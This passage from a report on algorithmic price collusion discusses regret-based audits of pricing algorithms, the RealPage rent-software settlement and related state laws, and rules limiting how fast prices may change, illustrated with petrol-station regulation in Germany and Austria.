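The 2024 audit required a firm to charge every possible price occasionally. Many firms would refuse, such as those that always end their prices in 99 cents. Hartline and colleagues dropped this requirement in 2025 by introducing pessimistic regret, which is the highest regret consistent with the data.

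The auditor assumes that demand never rises with price, so sales at an untried price can be no higher than sales at the nearest lower price the firm used. If the firm never used a lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought. The firm passes only if its regret is low even under these assumptions. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient and still reliably fail every firm whose regret persists.

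A firm still has to vary its prices to pass. Suppose seller 1 always charges its benchmark price of 0.50 and sells to about 40 per cent of buyers. The auditor has no evidence that a higher price would have lost customers. If seller 1 could have charged 1.00 and kept them all, it would have earned 0.36 per buyer instead of 0.16. Its pessimistic regret is therefore at least 0.20, and it fails even though its price was the best one available. A shop that seldom changes its prices would have the same problem.

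The 2025 version also lets an auditor use the frequency of each price over recent rounds in place of recorded probabilities, if the program changes its pricing slowly. Nobody has yet designed a test to confirm from the data that a program changes slowly enough.

### When the auditor does not know the firm's costs

The table shows how quickly seller 1's regret at the joint-profit prices shrinks as the unit cost the auditor assumes for the seller rises above the true 0.10.

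| Assumed cost | Most profitable price against 0.66 | Regret from charging 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| 0.26 | 0.60 | 0 |

An overestimate of 0.05 is enough to halve seller 1's regret.

In Hartline and colleagues' simulation of this market, two Q-learning programs competed for a million rounds and usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.006, the outcome would depend entirely on whether the auditor could rule out the higher cost. These estimates also leave out the formal margin of error, which for a million rounds would be far larger than any profit the seller could make.

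Hartline and colleagues therefore propose combining two legal approaches. The audit would be a per se rule, like Harrington's list of prohibited algorithms. Investigators would set the range of plausible costs case by case, as under the rule of reason, by studying the firm and its market and excluding costs too high to be credible. Regulators could also require software suppliers to log the costs their customers enter. These logs would help in cases like the simulation, where the programs had the correct costs and reached high prices anyway.

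This requires some of the work that the audit was meant to avoid, because the authority has to know costs quite precisely, as an electricity operator does when it sets a reference level. The audit also assumes that a firm's cost is constant throughout the record, which is a poor assumption for a petrol station, whose wholesale price may change every day. A related test for procurement auctions lets costs vary, but it needs every bidder's bids.

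The audit also cannot detect whether a firm ignored information that would have led it to charge less. Hartline and colleagues accept both gaps because courts already judge human managers without knowing what they privately believed about costs or demand, and because they intend the audit to address only the new problems that software creates.

### High prices without threats

The guarantee of competitive prices requires every seller to have low swap regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when only one does. In its main model, two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller gets every buyer. Buyers will pay up to 1, so that is the monopoly price. With prices in steps of 0.01, competitive prices are at most 0.02.

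Suppose one of two sellers uses a learning algorithm with no swap regret. The other draws its price each round from a fixed distribution, whatever its rival does, so it cannot threaten its rival. Yet Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated that if the second seller chooses the most profitable distribution, buyers pay more than two thirds of the monopoly price on average, and each seller earns about 0.36 per round.

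The fixed distribution puts a lot of weight on very high prices and spreads the rest over lower ones. The learning seller could undercut nearly all of these prices by charging about 0.36, but it earns just as much by charging 0.98 and selling only when its rival's price is higher. A small adjustment to the distribution makes 0.98 the better choice. The other seller then wins every round in which it draws a price below 0.98. Neither seller could earn much more by switching to a different algorithm, so the high prices can last.

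Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices stay well above the competitive level even without the ideal distribution, as long as the second seller does at least as well as it would by picking prices completely at random. The guaranteed profit is only about 1 per cent of the monopoly profit, and the much higher figures come from numerical calculations. A similar result holds when products differ, provided buyers are sensitive enough to price.

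If an authority audited both sellers, the learning seller would pass and the other would fail by a wide margin. With its rival's price at 0.98, the other seller could have charged 0.97 in every round and earned 0.97 instead of 0.36, so its regret is about 0.6. Hartline and colleagues therefore see no gap in their rule. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that prices become competitive when both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms and, in their main model, when both use common learning algorithms that meet only the weaker standard.

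But the second seller can have regret without having made a mistake, because regret is calculated as if the rival's prices would have stayed the same. If the second seller had charged 0.97 every time, the learning algorithm would soon have undercut it, and both would have earned less. The audit penalises the seller for taking its rival's reaction into account. A swap-regret rule therefore comes close to the order that Breyer thought impossible, with a statistical test to enforce it. Hartline and colleagues intend this, and consider it a problem when pricing algorithms optimise against their rivals' long-run reactions.

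The rule would also have to cover every important seller. An authority that audited only firms with learning software would miss a manager who kept to a fixed pattern of high prices. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Hartline would ban all pricing algorithms except those with no swap regret, but concedes that this would not prevent every bad outcome when the permitted algorithms compete with people.

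### Sellers that price badly

Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the work on collusion without threats, has a different objection to the audit. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he told Quanta Magazine, adding that this has not been illegal in the past. A shop owner who guesses a price and sticks to it may have as much regret as a colluding firm. Hartline and colleagues reply that good learning algorithms are easy to obtain, so a firm that wants to make money has no sound business reason to use a bad one. This is a reasonable answer for a large online retailer, but a weaker one for a small firm with few sales, which may not collect enough data to pass with any algorithm.

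The audit also fails sellers whose prices are too low. Suppose seller 2 charges 0.55 and seller 1 charges 0.40, below its best reply of 0.50. Seller 1 then earns 0.150 per buyer instead of 0.160, so its regret is about 0.010. That is more than its regret at the joint-profit prices, although buyers benefit from the lower price. Uncertainty about costs would not help seller 1, since 0.40 would be its best price only if its cost were below zero.

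An authority could avoid this by counting only the profit a seller gave up by not charging less. But the proof that low swap regret leads to correlated equilibrium would no longer apply as it stands, because it relies on sellers having nothing to gain from either raising or lowering their prices. Someone would have to show that the one-sided test still keeps prices down.

Like an order to maximise only current profit, the audit would penalise firms for planning ahead, for instance when they offer a discount to win customers who will return. An authority could accept such plans as a defence, but it would then have to examine the firm's reasons, which the audit was supposed to make unnecessary.

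### Information that learning creates

Some proposed rules would go further than the audit and require pricing algorithms to be independent of one another. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such rules can conflict with learning to compete. Their argument compares three kinds of equilibrium:

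| Equilibrium | What a firm's own price tells it about its rivals' prices |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing, because each firm chooses independently |
| Information-value-free equilibrium | Possibly something, but a single fixed price would earn the firm just as much |
| Correlated equilibrium | Possibly something that lets it earn more than any fixed price would |

Every Nash equilibrium is information-value-free, and every information-value-free equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Given everyone's payoffs, a computer can find an information-value-free equilibrium quickly. But Hartline and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm with no swap regret, and any opponent from a broad class of algorithms that adjust gradually, there are games in which play never gets close to such an equilibrium.

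In those games, the programs' choices become correlated in a way that is valuable to at least one of them, although neither sends a message or sees the other's choices. This happens because each program responds to its own results, which depend on what the other does. Hartline and colleagues conclude that a regulator trying to suppress every valuable signal between programs would also suppress competitive learning.

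The theorem shows that such games exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary markets are among them. In some models of price competition and auctions, researchers have proved that common learning algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium. In the theorem, each program's signals also come only from its own results. A landlord's software does not learn a competitor's unpublished rents and occupancy this way, because someone has to supply them. An authority could therefore ban supplying such data and still let the programs learn from their own sales.

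## Can regulators limit the data that pricing software uses?

American rental housing has become the main test of such a ban. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and for years the software used unpublished data from competing landlords. RealPage's settlement with the US Department of Justice is the most detailed specification so far of what data pricing software may use. Other settlements and several statutes set different limits.

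### The case against RealPage

The Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. According to the Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, two RealPage programs used competing landlords' rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The programs took this data from the software landlords use to run their buildings. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, adds that the data arrived nightly and included the rent tenants paid after discounts. A competitor looking at the landlord's website would see only the asking rent.

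The agreement requirement was less of an obstacle here than it would be for self-learning programs, because every landlord had signed a contract with RealPage. The complaint alleged that landlords had agreed through these contracts to share confidential data and to use software they knew would align their prices. RealPage also allegedly hosted meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to the local broadcaster WSOC-TV.

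RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, after the Department answered eight public comments. The summary of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), dated 18 May, calls the approval preliminary, but WSOC-TV also describes a final judgment. It reports that the judgment covers only the Department's claims and that North Carolina's own case continues. Renters had sued separately, and Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements with RealPage and large apartment companies. None of these settlements required a court to decide whether pooling the data was illegal.

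### What the software may read

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) separates two uses of data. RealPage first trains models on past data, for instance to predict how likely a tenant is to renew. The software later applies those models to a particular building to calculate a rent.

The software may not use nonpublic data from buildings with a different owner when it calculates a rent. It may use the landlord's own records and anything the public can easily find, such as asking rents, advertised discounts and vacancies. Anything a landlord tells an ordinary flat-hunter about these also counts as public, but telling RealPage something does not make it public.

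The training rules are looser. RealPage may train models on other owners' nonpublic data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The Department notes that 12 months is the most common length of an American lease and that only about 7 per cent run longer. RealPage may use rivals' rents to train only one of its three current models, the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved a new rent. It may not use them to estimate a market rent.

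The judgment also bars the three current models from identifying differences between places smaller than a state, and it bars any new model trained on such data from distinguishing between places within the country. The Department reasons that states tend to be larger than the local markets in which landlords compete, so a state-level model cannot easily coordinate rents in one city. But the judgment counts the District of Columbia as a state, so a model might still be allowed to treat that city separately.

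The ban on using rivals' data to calculate rents has two exceptions. For a building with less than two years of records, RealPage may use data from another owner's building if the landlord has nothing comparable. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not give the same data to competing owners in one area. RealPage may also keep using results from landlord surveys it conducted before 30 September 2024, but it may not run new surveys to recommend rents.

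### What the software may do with a price

Several of the terms cover settings that could raise rents regardless of what data the software used. According to the complaint, the software's recommendations could not fall below a floor based on competitors' rents, but could rise above the corresponding ceiling. The software must now let landlords allow recommendations as far below the floor as above the ceiling.

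The judgment applies the same principle to daily changes in recommended rents. The percentage limits on increases and cuts must be equal, and each landlord must choose the percentage. If the software could raise a rent by 5 per cent a day but lower it by only 2 per cent, it would need three days of cuts to reverse a single 5 per cent increase. Equal limits remove this bias towards higher rents, but the software may still recommend more increases than cuts.

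RealPage may not obstruct a landlord who rejects a recommendation, or reward one who accepts it. Landlords can still have the software accept recommendations automatically if each sets its own limits. When a building reaches its target occupancy, the software may use only that building's information to raise the recommended rent. RealPage also may not lower the target number of leases, because a lower target would make the software recommend a higher rent.

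### Checking compliance

A court-appointed monitor serves for three years from the approval of a work plan, and the Department can add up to 18 months. The monitor may inspect the software's code, interview staff and demand documents that show how RealPage trains its models and calculates rents. RealPage pays for the monitor's work, and its general counsel must certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The judgment lasts seven years, but the Department can end it after four.

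MacKay and Weinstein worry that someone would have to review every algorithm. That problem is less serious here, because one inspection of RealPage covers software that many landlords use. Inspecting thousands of retailers that had each built their own software would be much harder. Renters will learn little from the inspections, because the monitor's reports are generally confidential.

### Gaps in the data limits

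The judgment allows programs to respond to rivals' public prices. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues, programs reached high prices without using nonpublic competitor data, so a ban on such data would not have prevented those prices.

The judgment also allows landlords to supply some confidential data about competitors themselves. The Department says recommendations will rest solely on the landlord's own nonpublic data and on public data. But the judgment's definition of other owners' data excludes anything a landlord enters about a competitor. If a landlord phones a rival, learns its planned rents and enters them, the ban on using rivals' data to calculate a rent does not clearly apply. RealPage is not allowed to pass those figures to another owner or use them in training. The American Antitrust Institute is wrong that they can be used in training, but its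 concern about their use in recommendations is justified. The exchange between rivals could still violate section 1, but the authorities would have to find out about it to enforce the law.

The Institute also warns that the wording could let RealPage treat all its customers' buildings as one group and keep sharing data within it. This reading does not fit the definitions well and would defeat the purpose of the settlement. Under the judgment, the court must interpret the terms in light of that purpose and can enforce those that are specific and reasonably detailed, even if they are not perfectly clear.

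Its most serious objection is that competitors can coordinate through a common pricing rule without sharing any data. If RealPage recommended a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a city, each could adopt 10 per cent and be fairly confident that the others were raising rents too. The two-seller example shows why data limits do not prevent this. Suppose a supplier advises seller 1, whose unit cost is 0.10, and can see that seller 2 publicly charges 0.66. Recommending 0.52 would maximise seller 1's profit in that period, while recommending 0.60 would keep both sellers at the joint-profit prices. Both recommendations use the same permitted data, and the judgment does not specify which goal the software must pursue.

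In Eschenbaum's results for Australian batteries, some owners' bids seemed to take account of the profits of other owners with the same software. An inspector who checked only the data the software uses might find nothing wrong. Landlords' right to override the software's recommendations helps only if they have a reason to use it, and they have less reason if they expect their competitors to follow the software.

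### Stricter terms for landlords

The landlords in the case have accepted different terms. In March 2026, the US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina entered a *Final Judgment* (2026) against Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords. Greystar had also settled with several states for $7 million and agreed not to set rents with RealPage, according to WSOC-TV.

LivCor, a landlord based in Chicago, agreed to pay nine states the same amount. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026), dated 26 June, reports that the court approved the judgment. The Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) sets terms for LivCor's own pricing software that are stricter than RealPage's.

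| | RealPage's software | LivCor's own software |
|---|---|---|
| Outside landlords' nonpublic data in calculating a rent | No, with two exceptions | No |
| Outside landlords' nonpublic data in training | Only if at least 12 months old and not from active leases | No |
| Rents and occupancy pooled from different owners among its own customers | Rents only for one model's training; other data under the age limit | No |
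| Where the limits apply | Nationwide | Nine states |

LivCor may train its software on other pooled data from the buildings it manages, such as enquiries from prospective tenants. It may not ask competitors for confidential data to set rents, or use any they provide, whether by telephone, email or shared document. RealPage's judgment leaves a gap for data a landlord types in, and this ban closes it for LivCor.

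But LivCor may also license any software that complies with RealPage's judgment. It could therefore use RealPage models trained on competitors' old data, although it may not train its own software on that data. Now that the court has entered the judgment, RealPage's software does not need the certificate of compliance that other suppliers' software needs. These terms make it easier for LivCor to return to RealPage, the supplier at the centre of the case, than to try a new one.

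The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in July, describes similar limits on the software used by a third landlord, Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. Under the proposed judgment (Department of Justice, 2026), information does not count as nonpublic merely because a third party sells it by subscription. A data company could therefore sell landlords rent data that renters would never pay to see, and the subscription fee would not bring that data under the ban. Regulators would need a clearer test of what the public can realistically find.

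### Sharing a supplier without sharing data

All these judgments came from settlements, so they do not bind other software suppliers. General antitrust law usually allows competitors to license the same program. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, for example, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. Each hotel could ignore the software's recommendations, and the guests who sued did not allege that the software shared confidential data among the hotels.

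The Atlantic City claim that the Third Circuit revived in 2026 alleged that the software processed competitors' nonpublic data together. Such pooling seems to matter a great deal to whether this kind of claim can proceed. This encourages suppliers to stop pooling data, but gives them no reason to stop recommending the same price increase to every customer.

### What the statutes add

Legislators have also written rules that apply to companies outside these cases. California's AB 325 covers every industry, while the New York and San Francisco laws cover only housing. A bill in the US Senate, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, would apply nationwide.

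| Rule | What it bans | What remains lawful | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | Using or supplying a shared pricing algorithm that uses competitor data as part of an agreement to restrain trade; coercing another firm to adopt its recommended price | Using the same software without an agreement or coercion | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Knowingly or recklessly supplying or following rent recommendations from software that combines data from two or more owners | Software that uses only one owner's data | Took effect on 15 December 2025; RealPage had sued to block it in November |
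| San Francisco | Selling or using software that analyses nonpublic competitor data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies | Software that uses public data or the landlord's own data | City adopted it in 2024 |
| US Senate bill S.232 | Using or supplying a pricing algorithm that uses nonpublic competitor data or has learned from it | Algorithms that use public data | Introduced in January 2025 and sent to committee; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |

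Only the California law requires an agreement or coercion for every violation. Its definition of competitor data includes public prices, but two firms that independently buy the same software and follow its advice do not break the law. Its larger effect may be on court procedure, because a plaintiff under California's antitrust statute no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases should therefore reach the stage at which companies must hand over documents.

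New York's law is closer to a permitted region. It bans software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners, processes the data and recommends lease terms. The ban covers past rents and their use in training, so RealPage could comply with the federal judgment by using data more than a year old and still break New York's law. RealPage argues in its lawsuit that the state is restricting lawful speech, because the ban covers advice based on public information.

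San Francisco and the Senate bill restrict the use of nonpublic data instead. They don't cover software that only reads competitors' websites, which a landlord could do by hand. The Senate bill is stricter about training than the RealPage judgment because it has no exception for old data. A supplier that had trained a model on competitors' records would have to retrain it without them or withdraw it.

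### Learning creates information too

Hartline, Wang and Zhang object to rules of this kind because a program can create valuable information by learning to compete, even if nobody supplies it. In a simplified version of their proof, a program chooses among three actions in each of 1,000 rounds, without knowing that market conditions will change halfway through.

| Payoff per round | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
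|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 500 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Rounds 501 to 1,000 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Playing the same action for the whole period earns at most 0. Action 1 gains 250 and then loses 500, action 2 loses 500 and then gains 500, and action 3 always earns 0. But a program with no swap regret must earn at least 250.

1. In the first half it has to choose action 1, because conditions might never change and any other choice would then leave it with regret. This earns 250.
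2. After the change, it can continue with action 1 for at most 250 rounds. If it continued for longer, its total from action 1 would be negative, and it would have done better to choose action 3 every time it chose action 1.
3. It cannot switch to action 3, because action 2 now pays more. It therefore chooses action 2 for at least 250 rounds.

In the worst case, the program earns 250, loses 250 and earns 250 again. Its choices now depend on market conditions, since it chooses action 2 only after conditions have changed. It therefore earns at least 250 more than it would with any fixed action, using information obtained entirely from its own results.

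In the full theorem, a second learning program replaces the changing conditions. Two of its actions have almost equal payoffs, so it moves slowly from the worse to the better one, and the first program adapts. Hartline and colleagues show that this keeps play away from every information-value-free equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that the second program is what Hartline and colleagues call a smooth learner, meaning that its strategy shifts gradually when the difference in payoffs is small. Three common families of learning algorithms qualify, but algorithms that guess a strategy, test it and then jump to another do not. The theorem also assumes that after every round each program receives data on what all its actions would have earned, whereas a landlord usually finds out only whether someone took the flat at the asking rent. The proof relies on specially constructed games, a different one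 for each number of rounds, with a payoff difference small enough that the second program's strategy changes slowly.

Hartline and colleagues believe that current policy is moving towards a ban on every useful signal between pricing algorithms. They describe the California and New York laws and the Department of Justice's case as complete bans on these algorithms, and the Senate bill as a ban on all communication between them.

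That description is too broad. None of the rules would prohibit the program in the example, because RealPage still sells its software, California's rule requires an agreement or coercion, and the others concern data from competitors. Hartline and colleagues favour closer scrutiny of shared suppliers, common recommendations and data flows that pool competitors' sensitive information, so their result is compatible with the main terms of RealPage's judgment. The result would matter more if a court treated ordinary adaptation between separate programs as an exchange of information.

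### Is the data the right target?

Harrington, in critiques from 2025 and 2026 cited by Hartline and colleagues, thinks that restricting data sharing is the wrong remedy. The two-seller example supports this, because a supplier could recommend the price that maximises joint profit without any shared data. An authority might do better to regulate the software's goal, for instance by requiring it to maximise each customer's profit without counting the profits of its other customers. An inspector could check a program's code for a term that counts those other profits. Such a term would be harder to find in a large neural network, and the rule would not stop separate programs from learning to keep prices high.

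Data limits can also make pricing less accurate. RealPage maintains that its past use of pooled nonpublic data led to lower rents, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. This is possible, because where landlords often give private discounts, tenants pay less than the advertised rent, and software that uses only advertised rents may overestimate what a flat is worth. Better forecasts could also help a landlord cut the rent sooner when demand falls, but the same data would show the landlord if competitors had not cut theirs.

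The main argument for the limits is that private discounts are an important form of competition. If a landlord can offer a free month without the offer appearing in its competitors' software, those competitors are less likely to respond. The Department of Justice expects landlords who cannot see one another's confidential data to act more independently and compete harder for tenants. Evidence from Denmark fits this view, since discounts on concrete shrank after the authority published the prices that plants actually charged.

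Data limits also avoid much of the difficulty that Breyer saw in ordering firms to ignore their rivals. A landlord can comply by keeping certain records out of its software, without having to ignore its competitors. The limits help most where competitors share a software supplier and their real prices are secret. In online retail, where anyone can see most prices, a ban on nonpublic competitor data would remove much less of the information that helps sellers coordinate.

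The effect on rents will take time to measure. RealPage had 180 days from the court's initial order to change most of its software. The Department filed the settlement on 24 November 2025, so the deadline fell no earlier than late May 2026. Because leases usually last a year, only about half of tenants would have signed a new one by early December. New construction and local demand also affect rents, so a convincing study would have to compare buildings that used the software with similar ones that did not. That comparison could still miss part of the effect, because landlords without the software may have raised their rents in response to those with it.

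The American Antitrust Institute has asked the Department to keep monitoring rents in the affected cities and to reopen the case if rents stay above the competitive level. For five years, the judgment allows the Department to seek further measures if the existing ones have not fully solved the problem. But the Department would have to estimate what rents would be under competition before it could use high rents as evidence of this, and a rule about data was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

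## Can regulators limit how often and how quickly prices react to rivals?

RealPage's settlement still lets its software react to any publicly visible rent. In online retail, where most prices are public, some sellers react within hours. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed that this speed can raise prices even if no seller colludes, punishes a rival or uses private data. A regulator could limit when prices may change, or bar pricing software from using rivals' prices. Petrol retailing has had versions of the timing limit since 2001.

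### How a faster seller raises both prices

In Brown and MacKay's example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 − its own price + its rival's price. A seller's best reply to a rival's price p is to charge (1 + p)/2. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Now suppose that seller 1 sets its price once a week while seller 2 can reprice at any time. Seller 2 will always move to its best reply, and seller 1 knows this. Seller 1's profit from a price p₁ is therefore

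p₁ × (1 − p₁ + (1 + p₁)/2) = p₁ × (1.5 − 0.5p₁),

which is highest at a price of 1.50. Seller 2 replies with 1.25.

| | Same speed | Seller 2 reprices twice a week | Seller 2 reprices instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of seller 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Price of seller 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Profit of seller 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Profit of seller 2 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| Average price buyers pay | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.34 |

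If seller 2's price stayed at 1.25, seller 1 could raise its profit from 1.13 to about 1.27 by cutting its own price to 1.125. But seller 2 would immediately drop its price to about 1.06, leaving seller 1 with a profit of only about 1.05, so seller 1 has no reason to cut. Seller 2 always charges its most profitable price, so its response would not be a punishment. A best-choice audit would pass seller 2 and fail seller 1, whose regret is about 0.14, even though the high prices depend on seller 2's fast software.

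Equal speed does not always restore competition. Suppose both sellers install programs that charge 1 plus a third of the rival's price. Both prices settle at 1.50, which is the joint-profit level, and neither seller could earn more by switching to another program. The programs use no memory or threats. They keep prices high because each firm rewrites its program less often than the program changes prices, so its rival can count on the reaction. Brown and MacKay prove that such fixed rules can support many different prices, including low ones. In their simulations of sellers experimenting with these rules, prices tended to end above the competitive level.

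### Evidence from five online retailers

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They do not reveal which retailer is which. Two of the five could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day in the early morning, and two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

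The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest made 13 and 34 per cent more price changes to the same product over the next three days than in weeks when that retailer kept its price the same. These figures only count price changes, so they do not show whether the fast retailers were undercutting.

Price levels followed the order the model predicts. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 28 and 33 per cent more. Shipping costs do not seem to explain the gaps, judging from how prices varied with pack size. But the slow retailers' customers may have compared prices less, and data from only five retailers cannot rule this out.

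To estimate the total effect, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to these prices and simulated a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. They estimated that actual prices were 5 per cent higher than in the simulated market, profits 10 per cent higher and consumer surplus 4 per cent lower. These estimates depend on the model's accuracy, since nobody has observed the same retailers repricing at equal speed.

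The speed gap probably does not explain why margins rose at German petrol stations only when both local rivals had adopted pricing software. Brown and MacKay think this pattern points to collusion or to a pair of fixed reaction rules.

### What the proposed remedies would forbid

In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein suggest a common repricing hour, with no price changes allowed at any other time of day. An authority could check compliance by recording prices on retailers' websites, as Brown and MacKay did, although technical problems meant they captured only about 20 of the 24 hourly prices a day for each product. The rule would also have to cover coupons, loyalty discounts and delivery fees, because a retailer could vary those while keeping its posted price fixed.

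Brown and MacKay's model suggests two further weaknesses of timing rules. First, a rule that sets a maximum speed does not stop a firm from choosing to be slower than its rival. If both sellers in the example reprice twice a week, either one can raise its profit by 8 per cent by going back to once a week, because this restores the speed gap. An authority could require a retailer to resubmit its price every day, but it could not tell whether the retailer had really reconsidered it. Second, a timing rule still allows a firm to react to its rivals by a fixed formula. A program that uses rivals' prices from yesterday to set today's price can support high prices if the firm revises the formula only once a month.

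In the model, a ban on feeding rivals' prices into pricing software solves both problems, as long as it also covers managers who read a rival's website and reprice by hand. But even a review of every program might miss indirect reactions. If seller 1 in the example cuts its price by 0.10, seller 2 loses 0.10 in sales, so seller 2's program could detect the cut from its own sales records. If the authority also banned the program from using those records, the program couldn't learn about demand.

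In the example, a limit on how strongly sellers may react to a rival's price would forbid competitive behaviour before it forbade the program that supports the joint-profit price. A seller that plays its best reply changes its price by half of any change in its rival's price, while that program changes its price by only a third.

### Three rules for petrol stations

Governments have applied timing rules to petrol because stations change prices often and drivers complain that they cannot keep up.

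| | Price increases | Price cuts | Stations whose prices drivers can look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, from 2001 | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | All, from the afternoon before |
| Austria, from 2011 | Once a day | Any time | The cheaper half |
| Germany, from April 2026 | Once a day, at noon | Any time | All |

Only the Western Australian rule slows reactions to a price cut. Under the German and Austrian rules, a station can still match a cheaper rival within minutes, and fast matching discourages price cuts in Brown and MacKay's model. Those two rules are therefore weak tests of MacKay and Weinstein's proposal.

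### Germany's noon rule

The official text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (2026), applies to station operators and any company that sets their prices. A station that deliberately or carelessly raises a price outside the permitted time risks a fine of up to €100,000. Stations already report their prices to a federal transparency office, which must refer suspected breaches to the authorities of the German states.

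The early evaluation, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, used prices from about 15,000 stations for the 14 days before and after the rule began. It measured margins as the price before taxes minus the wholesale price in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp. Petrol margins rose by up to 8 cents a litre in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. The increase was about 0.8 cents smaller at large chains than at small and independent stations.

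The rule covered every station at once, so the evaluation has no comparison group. It assumes that margins would otherwise have continued on their earlier path. That is a strong assumption, because the Iran war had pushed up oil prices a month earlier and Easter fell in the second fortnight. The same law made it easier to challenge excessive wholesale fuel prices from the same day. The petrol result is still fairly convincing, because petrol margins had been steady before the rule and jumped as soon as it began. Diesel margins had already been swinging widely, so the lack of a significant effect on them is only weak evidence that the rule didn't affect them.

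*Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) offers an explanation for the increase. A station cannot raise its noon price if demand picks up later, so when demand is low at noon it charges more than it otherwise would. Suppose a station with a cost of €1.50 a litre would, without the rule, charge €1.80 when demand is low and €1.90 when it is high, and that high and low demand are equally likely later in the day. If demand is low at noon, the station charges about €1.83 under the rule. If demand then rises, it cannot raise its price to the €1.90 it would prefer.

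In this example the average price stays the same, but drivers gain slightly because the rule saves them money when they buy the most. The average price rises in Denter's model only if high demand is likely enough and much stronger than low demand. The station then charges the high price from noon and sells nothing until demand rises, because no customer will pay that price while demand is low. Few petrol stations would do that. The model also has only one station.

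Denter notes that competition could strengthen the same incentive. Setting the noon price too high is less risky than setting it too low, because a station can cut its price minutes later but must wait until the next day to follow its rivals' increase. Haucap, an economist who co-wrote the early evaluation and advised the German parliament on the bill, suggested moving the increase to the evening because he expected stations to hesitate over afternoon price cuts that would also reduce their margins overnight.

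The rule has achieved its other aim of making prices easier to follow. Prices now peak once a day instead of seven or eight times, and they are lowest in the late morning. A first government assessment, reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, found that prices now change six or seven times a day, down from more than 20, but have probably not fallen.

Although the rule is simple, Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the Bundeskartellamt recorded many deviations from it, which the states are examining. Independent stations say they have had trouble applying the rule, and about two thirds of those in a trade association survey want to abolish it, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend*. dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reports that the state of Schleswig-Holstein led a challenge to the rule in September 2026, and the matter went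 to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states.

### Mixed results from Austria

*Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act* (Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert, 2021) reports the most favourable estimate for a timing rule. Immediately after the Austrian rule took effect, petrol prices were 23.4 per cent lower, and diesel prices 6.6 per cent lower, than the paper estimates they would have been without it. These estimates come from the synthetic control method, which predicts prices from a weighted combination of places that did not adopt the rule.

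The timing rule alone is unlikely to have cut petrol prices by almost a quarter. Taxes and wholesale costs make up most of the pump price, so a station would usually have to give up more than its whole margin to cut it that much. The weighted combination may have been a poor match for Austria. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, used a related method on data from 2005 to 2018 and also found an initial price reduction in Austria. But the German evaluation describes the Austrian evidence as inconclusive, and Denter cites a laboratory experiment by Haucap and Müller in which the Austrian rule tended to raise prices and profits.

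Germany copied Austria's limit on price increases but not its limit on which stations price comparison apps show. In Austria, the apps show only the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to compete to appear. Haucap told the German parliament that this strengthens competition.

### How Perth's stations learned to coordinate

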